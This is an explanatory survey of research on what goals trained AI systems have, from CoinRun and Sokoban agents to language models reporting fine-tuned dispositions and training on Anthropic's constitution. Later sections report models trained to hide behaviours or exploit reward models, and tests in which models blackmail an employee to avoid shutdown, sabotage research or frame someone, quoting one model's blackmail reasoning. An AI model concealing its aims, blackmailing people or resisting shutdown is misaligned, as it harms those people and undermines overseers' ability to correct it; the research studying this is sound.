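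In every training level, the agent would have earned the same reward for getting the coin as for reaching the right-hand end, so the updates would have been the same whichever goal the designers had in mind. When Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

A replication, *CoinRun* (2023), shows that a success rate can be misleading about what an agent is trying to do. Its trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a simple program that picked at random among three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the small difference.

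The agent might have learned to head for the wall rather than to go right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through the wall. The agent kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, so its policy had learned to go right. The agent's critic, which predicts future reward, had instead learned to expect reward near the wall. It gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, and in 950 images the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to its predictions. So neither the policy nor the critic had learned about the coin.

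In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its rewards had not favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network's biases.

More varied training can separate the candidate goals. CoinRun agents did much better when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing coins anywhere in the last 20% of each training level was enough to make an agent seek them wherever they were. These were small networks that learned from scratch, so their preference for going right is weak evidence about today's systems. The ambiguity is more general, because for any training history, more than one goal would have earned the same rewards.

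Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not show a network that searches for ways to reach a goal. They define a goal by behaviour, asking whether a path looks more like that of an agent with some goal than that of an arbitrary policy. In a small grid world, a path that led reliably to the wrong square passed this test with a probability of 0.9999. A network that stored a direction for every square would pass as easily as one that planned its route.

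### Why behaviour alone cannot identify a goal

Moving the coin distinguished two goals because everyone assumed that the agent was competent. Without an assumption of that kind, even a complete record of an agent's behaviour in every situation would not reveal its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this by treating an agent as a pair. One part is a reward function $R$, and the other is a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The pair explains an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. They show that

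$$\text{for every policy }\pi\text{ and every reward function }R\text{, there is a planner }p\text{ with }p(R)=\pi$$

Any goal is consistent with any behaviour if the agent can be bad enough at pursuing it. The proof uses a planner that ignores its reward function and always outputs the policy $\pi$.

The workshop controller provides a less extreme case. Suppose we know its table of probabilities and see it run machine A every day. Three very different controllers would do this:

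| Planner | Value of paperclips | Machine A | Machine B | Switch off | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the highest value | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | A |
| Takes the lowest value | −1 | −0.7 | −0.2 | 0 | A |
| Always runs machine A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A |

The first controller maximises a function $R$ and the second minimises $-R$. They would still choose the same actions if the machines changed, because the action with the highest value under $R$ always has the lowest value under $-R$. The third would eventually choose differently from them if machine B became better at making paperclips. But the theorem also allows a planner that has no goal and copies what the first controller does in every situation.

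Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual way around no-free-lunch results, doesn't identify an agent's reward. Negating both the planner and the reward function takes very little code, so the reversed pair is almost as simple as the original. A planner that just follows $\pi$, paired with a reward of zero, is among the simplest explanations. The explanation a person would consider sensible is probably more complicated, because it has to specify which of the agent's actions were mistakes.

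Armstrong and Mindermann were studying how to infer human preferences, but their theorem applies to any policy, including a network's. It limits what an observer can infer, unlike the no-free-lunch theorem for search. In practice, people do work out what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour and cannot have learned them from observation alone.

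The three controllers behave alike, but editing a number inside them can reveal how they differ. Suppose the owner of the workshop can change the value of staples, which has been 0 in all three. If the owner sets it to 2, only the first controller switches from machine A to machine B, which makes staples more often. If the owner sets it to −2, only the second switches. Neither edit affects the third.

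In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong explains that someone might trace every step of an algorithm and still have to decide which part to call its preferences and which its beliefs. The simplest labelling may assign nearly everything to one part. Armstrong suggests adding assumptions about what preferences are like, for instance that new observations change them more slowly than beliefs. In the workshop, this assumption would pick out the right component, because the table of probabilities has to change as the machines wear out, while the values of paperclips and staples don't.

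### Planning inside a Sokoban network

Researchers have run this kind of internal test on networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network that was trained by reward and wasn't given a model of the game or a search procedure.

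Researchers looked for plans with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict information from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the player would later step onto it and from which direction, and another predicted whether the player would push a box off it and in which direction. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network held for that square. The probes did far better than similar ones that were given the board itself, so the network had computed much of its future route in advance.

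Bush and colleagues also made the network wait for five steps before its first move. The plan that the probes read from it improved during the wait, as it should if the network was searching. In training, the network began to solve more levels after a wait at about the time the probes could first read these plans.

To check that the network used its plans, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They then altered the network's activity by adding the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An attempt counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. Changes to the last layer redirected the player in 98.8% of attempts and a box in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size did so in 27.8% and 4.1%.

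These interventions changed the route but not the goal, which was still to put every box on a target. They are strong evidence that the network represents a plan, but they don't show that an operator could give it a different goal.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how a similar network builds its plans. The network's memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, and 59 of them hold parts of planned routes. A high number on a square means that a box or the player should leave that square in a particular direction. When the researchers kept erasing what these 59 grids had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%.

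The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, a little at a time. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and remove it if it leads nowhere. When two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. The researchers used their understanding of this process to multiply the weights that lengthen routes by 1.4, and the network then solved a level on a 40-by-40 board, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

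Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimiser, meaning a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. They also found that this goal differs from the reward. In training, each step reduced the reward by 0.1, so shorter solutions earned more, but the numbers that represent the network's routes do not include their length. The network usually chooses short routes because their two ends meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two routes.

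The network's preference for short routes is therefore tacit, like the chess program's tendency to move its queen. Its plans and the positions of the targets are explicit. Its aim of putting boxes on targets is somewhere in between. The weights make routes grow backwards from targets, and the studies did not find a separate goal function that someone could replace with, say, a preference for boxes in corners. The network is much closer to the robot with the map than to the one with 100 stored directions, but it has only part of what an explicit-goal agent has.

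### Information that does not guide action

Finding a goal or a value inside a network doesn't show that it affects what the network does. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan et al., 2026) tested three language models as agents, the largest with 32 billion weights. In one task, the agent had to cross a 5-by-5 grid with obstacles, seeing only the neighbouring squares and remembering those it had already seen. The researchers trained a linear probe on the model's activity to estimate how far from the goal each possible move would leave the agent, given what it had seen so far.

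In 34.2% to 58.3% of the situations tested, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move while the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2% of situations. The probe remained accurate when the agent had to make a detour, so it was not just measuring the straight-line distance to the goal. In a simulated online shop, the probe was right and the model wrong in about 40% of cases.

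The probe might have extracted information that the model never put together for its own use. Consistent with this, pushing the model's activity in the direction the probe found affected its choices only weakly and inconsistently. Luo and colleagues then measured how the activity naturally differs between better and worse options and pushed it in that direction instead, which influenced the choices more reliably. When they used the probe to decide which option to favour, the largest model's average score in the shop rose from 0.358 to 0.452 out of 1.

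The Sokoban plans count as representations because they guide what the network does. The values that Luo and colleagues first read from the language models mostly don't count as representations, even though they were accurate.

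## Whether language models can state goals they were trained into

Unlike the networks that play CoinRun and Sokoban, a language model can answer questions in words, so researchers can train a disposition into it and then ask it what the disposition is. They usually train the disposition in by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples. If the examples show a behaviour without describing it, the model cannot answer by repeating a description from its training data.

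### Writing down a function learned from examples

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, ran an early experiment of this kind with arithmetic functions instead of goals. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, already an old model at the time, to predict the outputs of 19 functions, such as $x+14$, $x \bmod 2$ and $x/3$ rounded down, each named with six random letters. A typical training example was a few lines of Python that applied one function to a whole number between −99 and 98 and gave the result.

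Such an example contains the same information as a black-box query. One pair does not determine the rule. If 19 gives 6, the function might subtract 13 or divide by 3 and round down. A second pair, in which 40 gives 13, rules out subtracting 13.

After training, the researchers asked the model to define each function, with no examples in the prompt and no written reasoning before the answer. It wrote correct definitions for most of the simple functions. It also did well in a separate test on functions with large constants, such as $x+883$, which were probably rare in its original training text.

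The model could also work out a function's input from its output. Someone who can only query $x+14$ has to try inputs until one gives 20, whereas someone who knows the rule can calculate that the input must be 6. Earlier research had found that language models often fail to reverse facts they have seen in only one order. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the model succeeded here because the functions were simple and it already knew how to invert such functions.

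A model might answer "$x+14$" fairly often whatever its training, so as a baseline the researchers measured how often the model gave each correct definition when asked about one of the other functions. A model that picked one of the 19 definitions at random would be right one time in 19. They also put up to 200 training examples in the prompt of a model that had not been fine-tuned, and this worked less well than fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model had therefore probably worked out the rules during training, rather than recalling individual examples when asked.

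The model had trouble with functions that combine multiplication and addition. When it had to apply two functions in sequence, it beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points. In another task, each example used one of two unnamed functions, and nothing in the data indicated that there were two. Models learned to produce the right outputs almost perfectly, but they did poorly, though better than the baseline, when asked to pick the two functions from a list of five. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both.

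So a learner that sees only examples of a rule can still come to know the rule. This may not apply directly to reward, for two reasons. First, these models learned to predict the function's output, as a critic predicts reward, but a policy trained by reward never has to predict reward. Second, the functions had short definitions, which most possible functions lack.

### Dispositions that no example described

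In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of risky choices between lotteries, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a second case, in which a model trained on examples of insecure code said that the code it writes is insecure.

A third case comes closest to a goal. In the game Make Me Say, the model chats with a user who does not know that a game is going on. The model wins if the user says a target word such as "ring", the model never says it, and the user cannot tell which word the model was after (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025, *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*). To play well, the model has to find different ways of getting the user to say the word in different conversations. Researchers then ask the model which word it wants the user to say.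 The question reveals that there is a target word, and some versions include the right answer in a list of ten, so a correct answer is weaker evidence than an unprompted one would be.

Bozoukov and colleagues tested how little training is enough to produce such reports. They used low-rank adapters, the small sets of additional weights that Thinking Machines used in its experiments on reward. An adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. At rank 1, the thin matrices are one column and one row, so an adapter for a 4,000 by 4,000 weight matrix has 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million. A rank-1 adapter computes one number from the layer's input and shifts the layer's output along a fixed direction in proportion to that number. The researchers also tried a steering vector, which shifts the output by the same amount whatever the input. The table gives the share of answers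 that described the disposition correctly, using the best single layer for the rank-1 adapters.

| Training | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 32, all layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Rank 1, one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| One steering vector | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) takes the steering result as a sign that such reports come at least partly from an introspective mechanism. But a vector that pushes everything the model writes towards risk would make both risky choices and the word "risky" more likely, without the model examining anything. Bozoukov and colleagues found that the vectors for risk and for insecure code pointed in almost unrelated directions, and that neither worked well in place of the other. This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning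 switches on a single, general faculty of self-description.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested reports that had to be much more detailed. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom chose between things of one kind. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area. For each character they drew five weights $w_i$ at random between −100 and 100. The character always preferred the option with the higher total

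$$U(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{5}w_i\,x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the option's score on attribute $i$, rescaled so that different attributes are comparable. This is a goal function like the workshop controller's, with condos in place of trays.

Suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and floor area a weight of −40, and ignores the rest. A condo that scores 0.9 for height and 0.7 for area is worth 72 − 28 = 44, and one that scores 0.5 and 0.2 is worth 40 − 8 = 32, so Macbeth chooses the first. A buyer who likes large condos would choose it too, so one choice reveals little about the weights. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each learned from 50 choices per character, which provide at most 50 bits of information about the five weights.

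The researchers used new choices to estimate the weights each model was applying. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the smaller model. The researchers then asked the models, in separate conversations, how heavily they weighed each attribute. The stated weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 and 0.50, respectively. This is far better than chance, but a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation. After further training on accurate reports for half the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

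The experiment used supervised training, in which each choice came with the right answer. In the three-action example, a rewarded sample caused the same update as a label, so training by reward could plausibly leave a similar trace, but the experiment did not test this.

### Introspection adapters

Models often know more about their dispositions than they volunteer. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, built a general tool for drawing such reports out of models fine-tuned from the same original. It works as follows:

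1. The researchers fine-tune many copies of one model, giving each a known behaviour, such as always choosing the cheapest home or mentioning tidal pools in any context.
2. For each copy they write a description of the behaviour in the first person.
3. They attach one additional adapter to all the copies in turn. They train only this adapter, so that each copy answers general questions about its habits with the description written for it.
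4. They apply the adapter to copies they had held back, and another language model scores the resulting reports for accuracy. Direct preference optimisation then makes accurate reports more likely than invented ones.
5. They attach the finished adapter to a new model whose behaviour it has never seen, and ask the same general questions.

The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models that Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made from Llama 3.3 70B. It covers 14 behaviours, including flattery and secret loyalty to a country. The researchers instilled each behaviour using either example conversations or written documents, and combined each method with two ways of training the model not to disclose the behaviour. An AI agent questions a model, uses whatever tool it has, and succeeds if any of its ten guesses about the hidden behaviour is right.

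With an introspection adapter, the agent succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best method that examines a model's internal activity. The lead may be smaller, because Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for the best tool in their paper. Self-report also doesn't account for all of the 59%. In the same paper, an agent with no special tool found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs, partly because habits such as flattery show up in ordinary conversation. The models' self-reports were correct at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

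Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter draws out an ability the model already has. On a 14-billion-parameter model, a rank-1 adapter on a single layer did 69% as well as a full one. Many AuditBench models also readily described their behaviour before Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to.

The adapter's main weakness is that it tends to report one of the behaviours it was trained on even when the model it is attached to has none of them. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested a published adapter on eight fine-tuned models. For each of 100 questions, they checked whether any of five answers named the right behaviour. The adapter got every question right for a model that inserts French phrases into its answers. It got none right for a model that switches entirely to French when a particular marker appears, and at least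 99% of its answers about that model confidently described some other behaviour. Changing only the first model's fine-tuning settings reduced the adapter's success from almost complete to almost none. A fluent, specific report is therefore weak evidence on its own.

### Many habits and one aim

In 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Samuel Marks trained a model whose many different habits all served one hidden aim, which was to exploit errors in reward models. One such error might be that recipes score higher if they mention chocolate. The researchers had invented the errors, so a person reading the model's answers could not recognise these habits as exploitation.

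Anthropic then ran an auditing game in which four teams investigated the model. One technique from this work was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Training a model to keep a secret as the assistant may not stop it from revealing the secret in another role.

Anthropic later released a copy built on Llama 3.3 70B. It trained this copy on documents about the errors and demonstrations of exploiting them, and used direct preference optimisation to discourage disclosure. Shenoy and colleagues attached an introspection adapter to the copy and asked it 100 general questions. It reported 16 of its 52 habits, compared with 2 without the adapter. It never said that it was trying to get high scores from reward models.

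One explanation is that the model has no internal state that represents the aim. Like the mail robot with 100 stored directions, it might have 52 habits that together serve a purpose it doesn't represent. But one of the 16 reported habits wasn't in the demonstrations, and the model acquired it by generalising. The network therefore learned something beyond the habits it practised.

The adapter could also be the cause. Each of its training examples paired one model with one behaviour, so none of them trained it to name an aim that explains many behaviours. A different method supports this explanation. *Split Personality Training* (2026) adds a second, honest persona that reviews the model's answers. The persona's training data included none of the fictional errors. When asked without the persona, the copy admitted to exploiting reward models 0% of the time. Kutsyk and Zieliński report that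 the persona's reviews detected the exploitation 96% of the time. But flagging a suspect answer is easier than stating, unprompted, what all the answers have in common.

### Changes that nobody intended

In all these experiments, somebody chose the disposition and knew the right answer. A follow-up, *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, August 2026), removed this condition by using 213 models that members of the public had fine-tuned for their own purposes. The researchers measured how willing each model was to comply with harmful requests in 13 categories, compared with the model it came from. They then trained adapters to report whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither.

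They also redesigned the adapter. An ordinary introspection adapter receives the input to each layer, and its output is added to the change that fine-tuning makes. The new version receives that change as a separate input, so it can compare what the original weights would have produced with what fine-tuning added.

The hardest test used new models and new categories of request. For models based on Qwen3-14B, the new adapter got the direction right 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.0% for the ordinary adapter and 48.4% for always giving the most common answer from the training data. For models based on Gemma 3, the new adapter scored 51.9%, barely above the 51.0% from the same constant-answer baseline. When only the categories were new, a simple probe did better on average than either adapter. An adapter also lets a model describe what changed, which a probe cannot do, and these descriptions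 were much better than those from models without an adapter. Even so, models report side effects of training much less reliably than behaviours instilled on purpose.

### Where an accurate report comes from

A language model does not receive its weights as input, so they affect its answers only through the activity they produce. It may have useful access to its weights only in the sense that the weights responsible for a behaviour also help produce its report of that behaviour. Researchers can, however, give a model weights to read directly, either its own or another model's. *WaXup* (2026) discusses systems in which a language model takes in the changes that fine-tuning made to another model's weights and describes what those changes do.

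A model could also give an accurate report by guessing. Most people like high ceilings, so a model that reported this preference would often be right. Plunkett and colleagues ruled this out by drawing the weights at random and putting the same questions to models without the fine-tuning, whose answers correlated with the weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. They also asked for choices and reports in separate conversations, so the models could not refer to their earlier choices.

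Models that resemble one another can describe their ordinary behaviour fairly well by guessing from what AI systems are like in general. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions about their own behaviour with what they actually did. The average of other models' predictions about themselves matched a model's behaviour better than its own predictions did, with scores of 0.35 and 0.24. Such guesses don't work for randomly chosen preferences.

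Another control trains a model and an outsider model on the same record of the first model's behaviour, then has both predict what the first model will do next. If the first model has private information about itself, it should predict better than the outsider. Felix Binder and colleagues found such an advantage in 2024. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports no advantage in the same comparison with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that even a real advantage might come from simulation. A model can work out what it would answer and base its prediction on that, without knowing why it would answer that way.

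Researchers disagree about how to explain the results that remain once these explanations are excluded. Lindsey holds that models that describe a trained disposition must be using privileged access to their own internals. Plunkett and colleagues are more cautious, and allow that training a model to take risks may simply also train it to call itself risk-seeking. Their own experiment is open to a similar reading because the preferences belonged to characters such as Macbeth. A model might have learned a fact about Macbeth the way other models learned the definition of a function.

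Singh and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a model introspects only if it has internal states that are about its other internal states. Their example is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain quantity is unusually large. The rule could be very accurate without involving any state that is about another. This distinction matters for claims about self-awareness, but for learning what a model's goal is, it may be enough that the report and the behaviour have the same cause, so that they change together.

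Kutsyk and Zieliński found some evidence of such a link using their own adapter, which they train separately for each model. They applied it to one model at five points while it was learning to switch to French. When the model had learned little of the behaviour, at most 8% of the questions produced a correct report. Once it had learned most of it, more than half did. Reports that merely repeated the training data should have appeared much earlier.

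In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for the shared cause directly. They repeated the experiment on characters' preferences with open models, training only on choices. A model with 32 billion weights learned to choose well long before it could report its preferences accurately. After 1,000 training steps, its choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its own choices at only about 0.25. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Models with 4 and 8 billion weights also learned to choose well, but their reports tended to correlate negatively with their choices, which the researchers could not explain.

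By the later stage, the 32-billion-weight model stored the preferences five or six layers earlier than before. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that the parts of the network that put information into words can use it only if it arrives early enough. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a 14-billion-weight model that had failed to report its preferences, and its reports became markedly more accurate.

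They then trained 32 pairs of models on new characters, with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter in each pair, and measured how much each part of the added weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns of contributions had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. When the researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task, the accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer of them to recover the same share of the other task. The similarity scores of the two groups overlap, so a low score does not show that a particular model's report is wrong. A model with a low score might have learned an accurate description of its preferences separately from the preferences, and further training could then change its choices without changing its reports.

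## Goals given to language models in words

People usually give a language model its goal in writing. They often put it in the prompt, the text the model reads before it acts, which doesn't change the model's weights. Developers also train models on text that explains how the model should act and why, so that the model can use it later without having it in the prompt.

### A goal in the prompt

Suppose the workshop's owner replaces the controller with a language model. The prompt contains the table of probabilities and the value of each kind of tray. A capable model can work out which machine to run, and the same model can switch to the other machine if the owner changes the values. The prompt specifies the goal, much as the vector does in zero-shot reinforcement learning, so the model needs no rewards to find out what the owner wants. The model can assess trays that no machine has produced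 yet and can repeat the instruction when asked, so it has access to the goal and can report it.

Most prompts state goals less exactly than a formula would. In one version of a safety test that Lynch and colleagues published in 2025, a model handles email at a fictional company and has the goal of serving American interests. The prompt has no formula for valuing each outcome, so the model has to rely on what it learned about those interests in training.

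The controller's planner always uses the goal function, because it has nothing else to maximise. A language model processes an instruction as text, like the rest of the prompt, and the weights determine how much the instruction affects the model's behaviour.

A model that has only been pretrained tends to continue a text rather than obey it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted such a model to write stories about well-behaved AIs, so they wrote the beginning of a document that a story would naturally continue. It contained the AI company Anthropic's principles for its model Claude, a sentence introducing a story by Claude, and a title. Developers train models further to make them follow instructions. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) lists four steps towards safe AI, and the first is for developers to ensure that models follow instructions.

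The same written rule can guide one model's actions and hardly affect another's. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) varied the wording of a rule in the prompt, from "must" to weaker verbs such as "recommend". GPT-OSS, Qwen 3.5 and Llama 4 almost always obeyed, whatever the verb. Grok and DeepSeek mostly stopped obeying when the wording was weaker than an order, while Gemini's compliance depended on the size of the fine. Compliance fell sharply across the models when a manager claimed to authorise an exemption or when the board issued a cost-cutting policy.

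### Training on the text of the rules

A developer can use written rules to train a model without showing it the rules. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, perhaps following written guidelines. In the original form of Constitutional AI, another AI judges the answers by written principles. Either way, the model has to learn the rules from the judgments.

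OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that includes the rules in the training data:

1. The developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any data about safety.
2. They give it requests together with the relevant safety rules, and it writes out its reasoning about the rules before each answer.
3. A reward model that can read the rules filters the results.
4. The developers delete the rules from the prompts and train the model to produce the same reasoning and answers without them. The model now has to recall the rules from its weights.
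5. They continue with reinforcement learning, using the reward model that can read the rules.

One of OpenAI's examples shows what the written reasoning adds to the reward. A user asks, in a simple cipher, how to pay for a pornographic website without the police tracing the payment. A high reward for refusing would be consistent with a rule against pornography, a rule against anonymous payments or a rule against helping people evade the law. The model's reasoning states that running such a site may be legal and gives the user's wish to hide from the police as the reason to refuse. Training on that reasoning distinguishes the three rules, whereas training on the reward alone would need more examples to do so.

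OpenAI found that its o1 model, trained this way, was better than GPT-4o and two competitors' models at refusing harmful requests, and refused fewer harmless ones. But o1 reasoned at length before answering and the other models did not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning the rules.

The method trains the model to write about a rule and to act on it, and a model could in principle learn to write about the rule better than it learns to follow it. Some evidence suggests that written reasoning does affect decisions. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models navigate grid worlds described in text. When they inserted the reasoning from one decision into another and made the model act at once, its action followed the inserted reasoning. Editing the model's internal activity while it reasoned gave them much less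 control.

### Training on a constitution

Anthropic's constitution for Claude explains how Claude should act and why. Kutasov and colleagues taught the constitution to models mainly through documents that resemble ordinary internet text. A language model first lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and divides them into several thousand subtypes. It then drafts documents of each subtype that discuss the constitution or show an AI following it, and a fresh copy of the model revises them. A pretrained model learns to predict these documents, then goes through conversation training and reinforcement learning.

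The researchers also turned the documents into conversations in which a user asks about Claude's values and the assistant answers. Models trained on the documents remembered the constitution better than models trained on the conversations. The researchers' explanation is that pretraining gets a model used to learning facts from documents, whereas training on conversations might teach it only that the assistant makes up answers to such questions.

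A model can predict a document about honesty without being honest. To find out whether this kind of training changes a model's actions, Kutasov and colleagues used tests in which the model works on its own and can reach its goal by doing something seriously wrong. In one, it learns that an employee who is about to shut it down is having an affair, and it can blackmail him. In the others, it can sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

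They started with the most direct approach, training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of invented dilemmas much like the tests, in which the assistant always behaved well. They then made a second version in which the assistant also explained its values. To get these explanations, they added instructions about ethics to the prompt and deleted those instructions before training, much as OpenAI does with its safety rules. In a third set, the user, not the AI, faces an ethical dilemma, and Claude gives advice in line with the constitution. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over the three tests.

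| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour only | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The first two sets of examples contain the same kind of good behaviour, so the difference between 15% and 3% suggests that the explanations mattered. The quality of the advice also mattered. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view.

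A separate automated audit covered a much wider range of situations. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, even with 85 million tokens. The model trained on advice did best in the audit's overall category of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on the test-like dilemmas. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those dilemmas.

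In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In a smaller model, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results show that training on written principles can affect actions in very different situations, but not that a model looks up a principle and applies it. Kutasov and colleagues think Sonnet 4 often treated the blackmail test as the beginning of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in science fiction. It was more likely to sabotage research when the prompt gave it a name other than Claude. New stories might help simply by changing what the model expects an AI character to do, and the researchers are unsure whether any stories about kind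 AIs would work just as well.

The style of the training text may also matter more than its stated reasons. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) traced blackmail by a version of Google's Gemini largely to the model that had written its training examples. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the blackmail, but deleting the prompts did not. This could help explain why filtering out bad behaviour achieved so little in Anthropic's experiment. It could also mean that the better examples passed on a disposition that wasn't in the explanations.

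### How far the training carries over

A similar experiment at OpenAI was much less successful. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 documents in which AIs choose to behave well, another on the same number in which they choose to behave badly, and the third on neither set. All three then received the same reasoning training.

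On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. In more realistic conversations, the first two did about equally well on most tests, though the copy that had read about badly behaved AIs did better on one test. When working as agents, the three copies had similar average scores. On blackmail, however, the copy with the good examples behaved best, followed by the copy with the bad examples and then the third.

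OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, which were fictional scenarios rather than discussions of the model's own principles. Anthropic combined its documents with other training, which may explain the difference. OpenAI's result still shows that hundreds of millions of tokens about good behaviour are not enough by themselves.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the company's models, is also cautious. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some training carries over much better than other training. Their dilemmas with good behaviour are an example of poor generalization, and 19%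 is still a high rate of blackmail.

### Reciting a principle and acting on it

Kutasov and colleagues quote reasoning from a model that chose blackmail. The model wrote that using the affair could count as blackmail, added that its primary directive was to serve American interests, and went ahead. After training on advice, a model in the same situation considered blackmail, rejected it and accepted the shutdown. It still had the goal from the prompt, but concluded that the goal did not justify every means.

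Good answers to questions about ethics are weak evidence of good conduct. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the models that misbehaved in the study by Lynch and colleagues had scored well on ordinary safety tests. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) measures the gap between answers and conduct by asking a model what another person should do in a situation, then placing the model in a matching situation as an agent and recording what it does. It concludes that the training a model receives after pretraining determines whether the model acts on its own moral judgment.

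Promises can be just as uninformative. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), before AI agents came under pressure to break the rules, they said how committed they were to following them. A judge rated every commitment at least 4 out of 5. Gemma then broke the rules in 2.9% of runs, DeepSeek in 5.5% and GLM in 6.2%. Because all the agents had promised to comply, their promises couldn't be used to predict which runs would end in a violation.

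Kutasov and colleagues checked whether their models had merely memorised the constitution. Models that recalled it better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less often. This is encouraging, but the models were trained on different numbers of documents, and training on more documents could improve recall and behaviour separately. Reinforcement learning improved the models' recall without improving their answers to the open-ended questions.

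The models also answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe, and the difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can apparently learn the constitution partly as facts about a character called Claude, much as the models in the earlier experiment may have learned facts about Macbeth's taste in condos.

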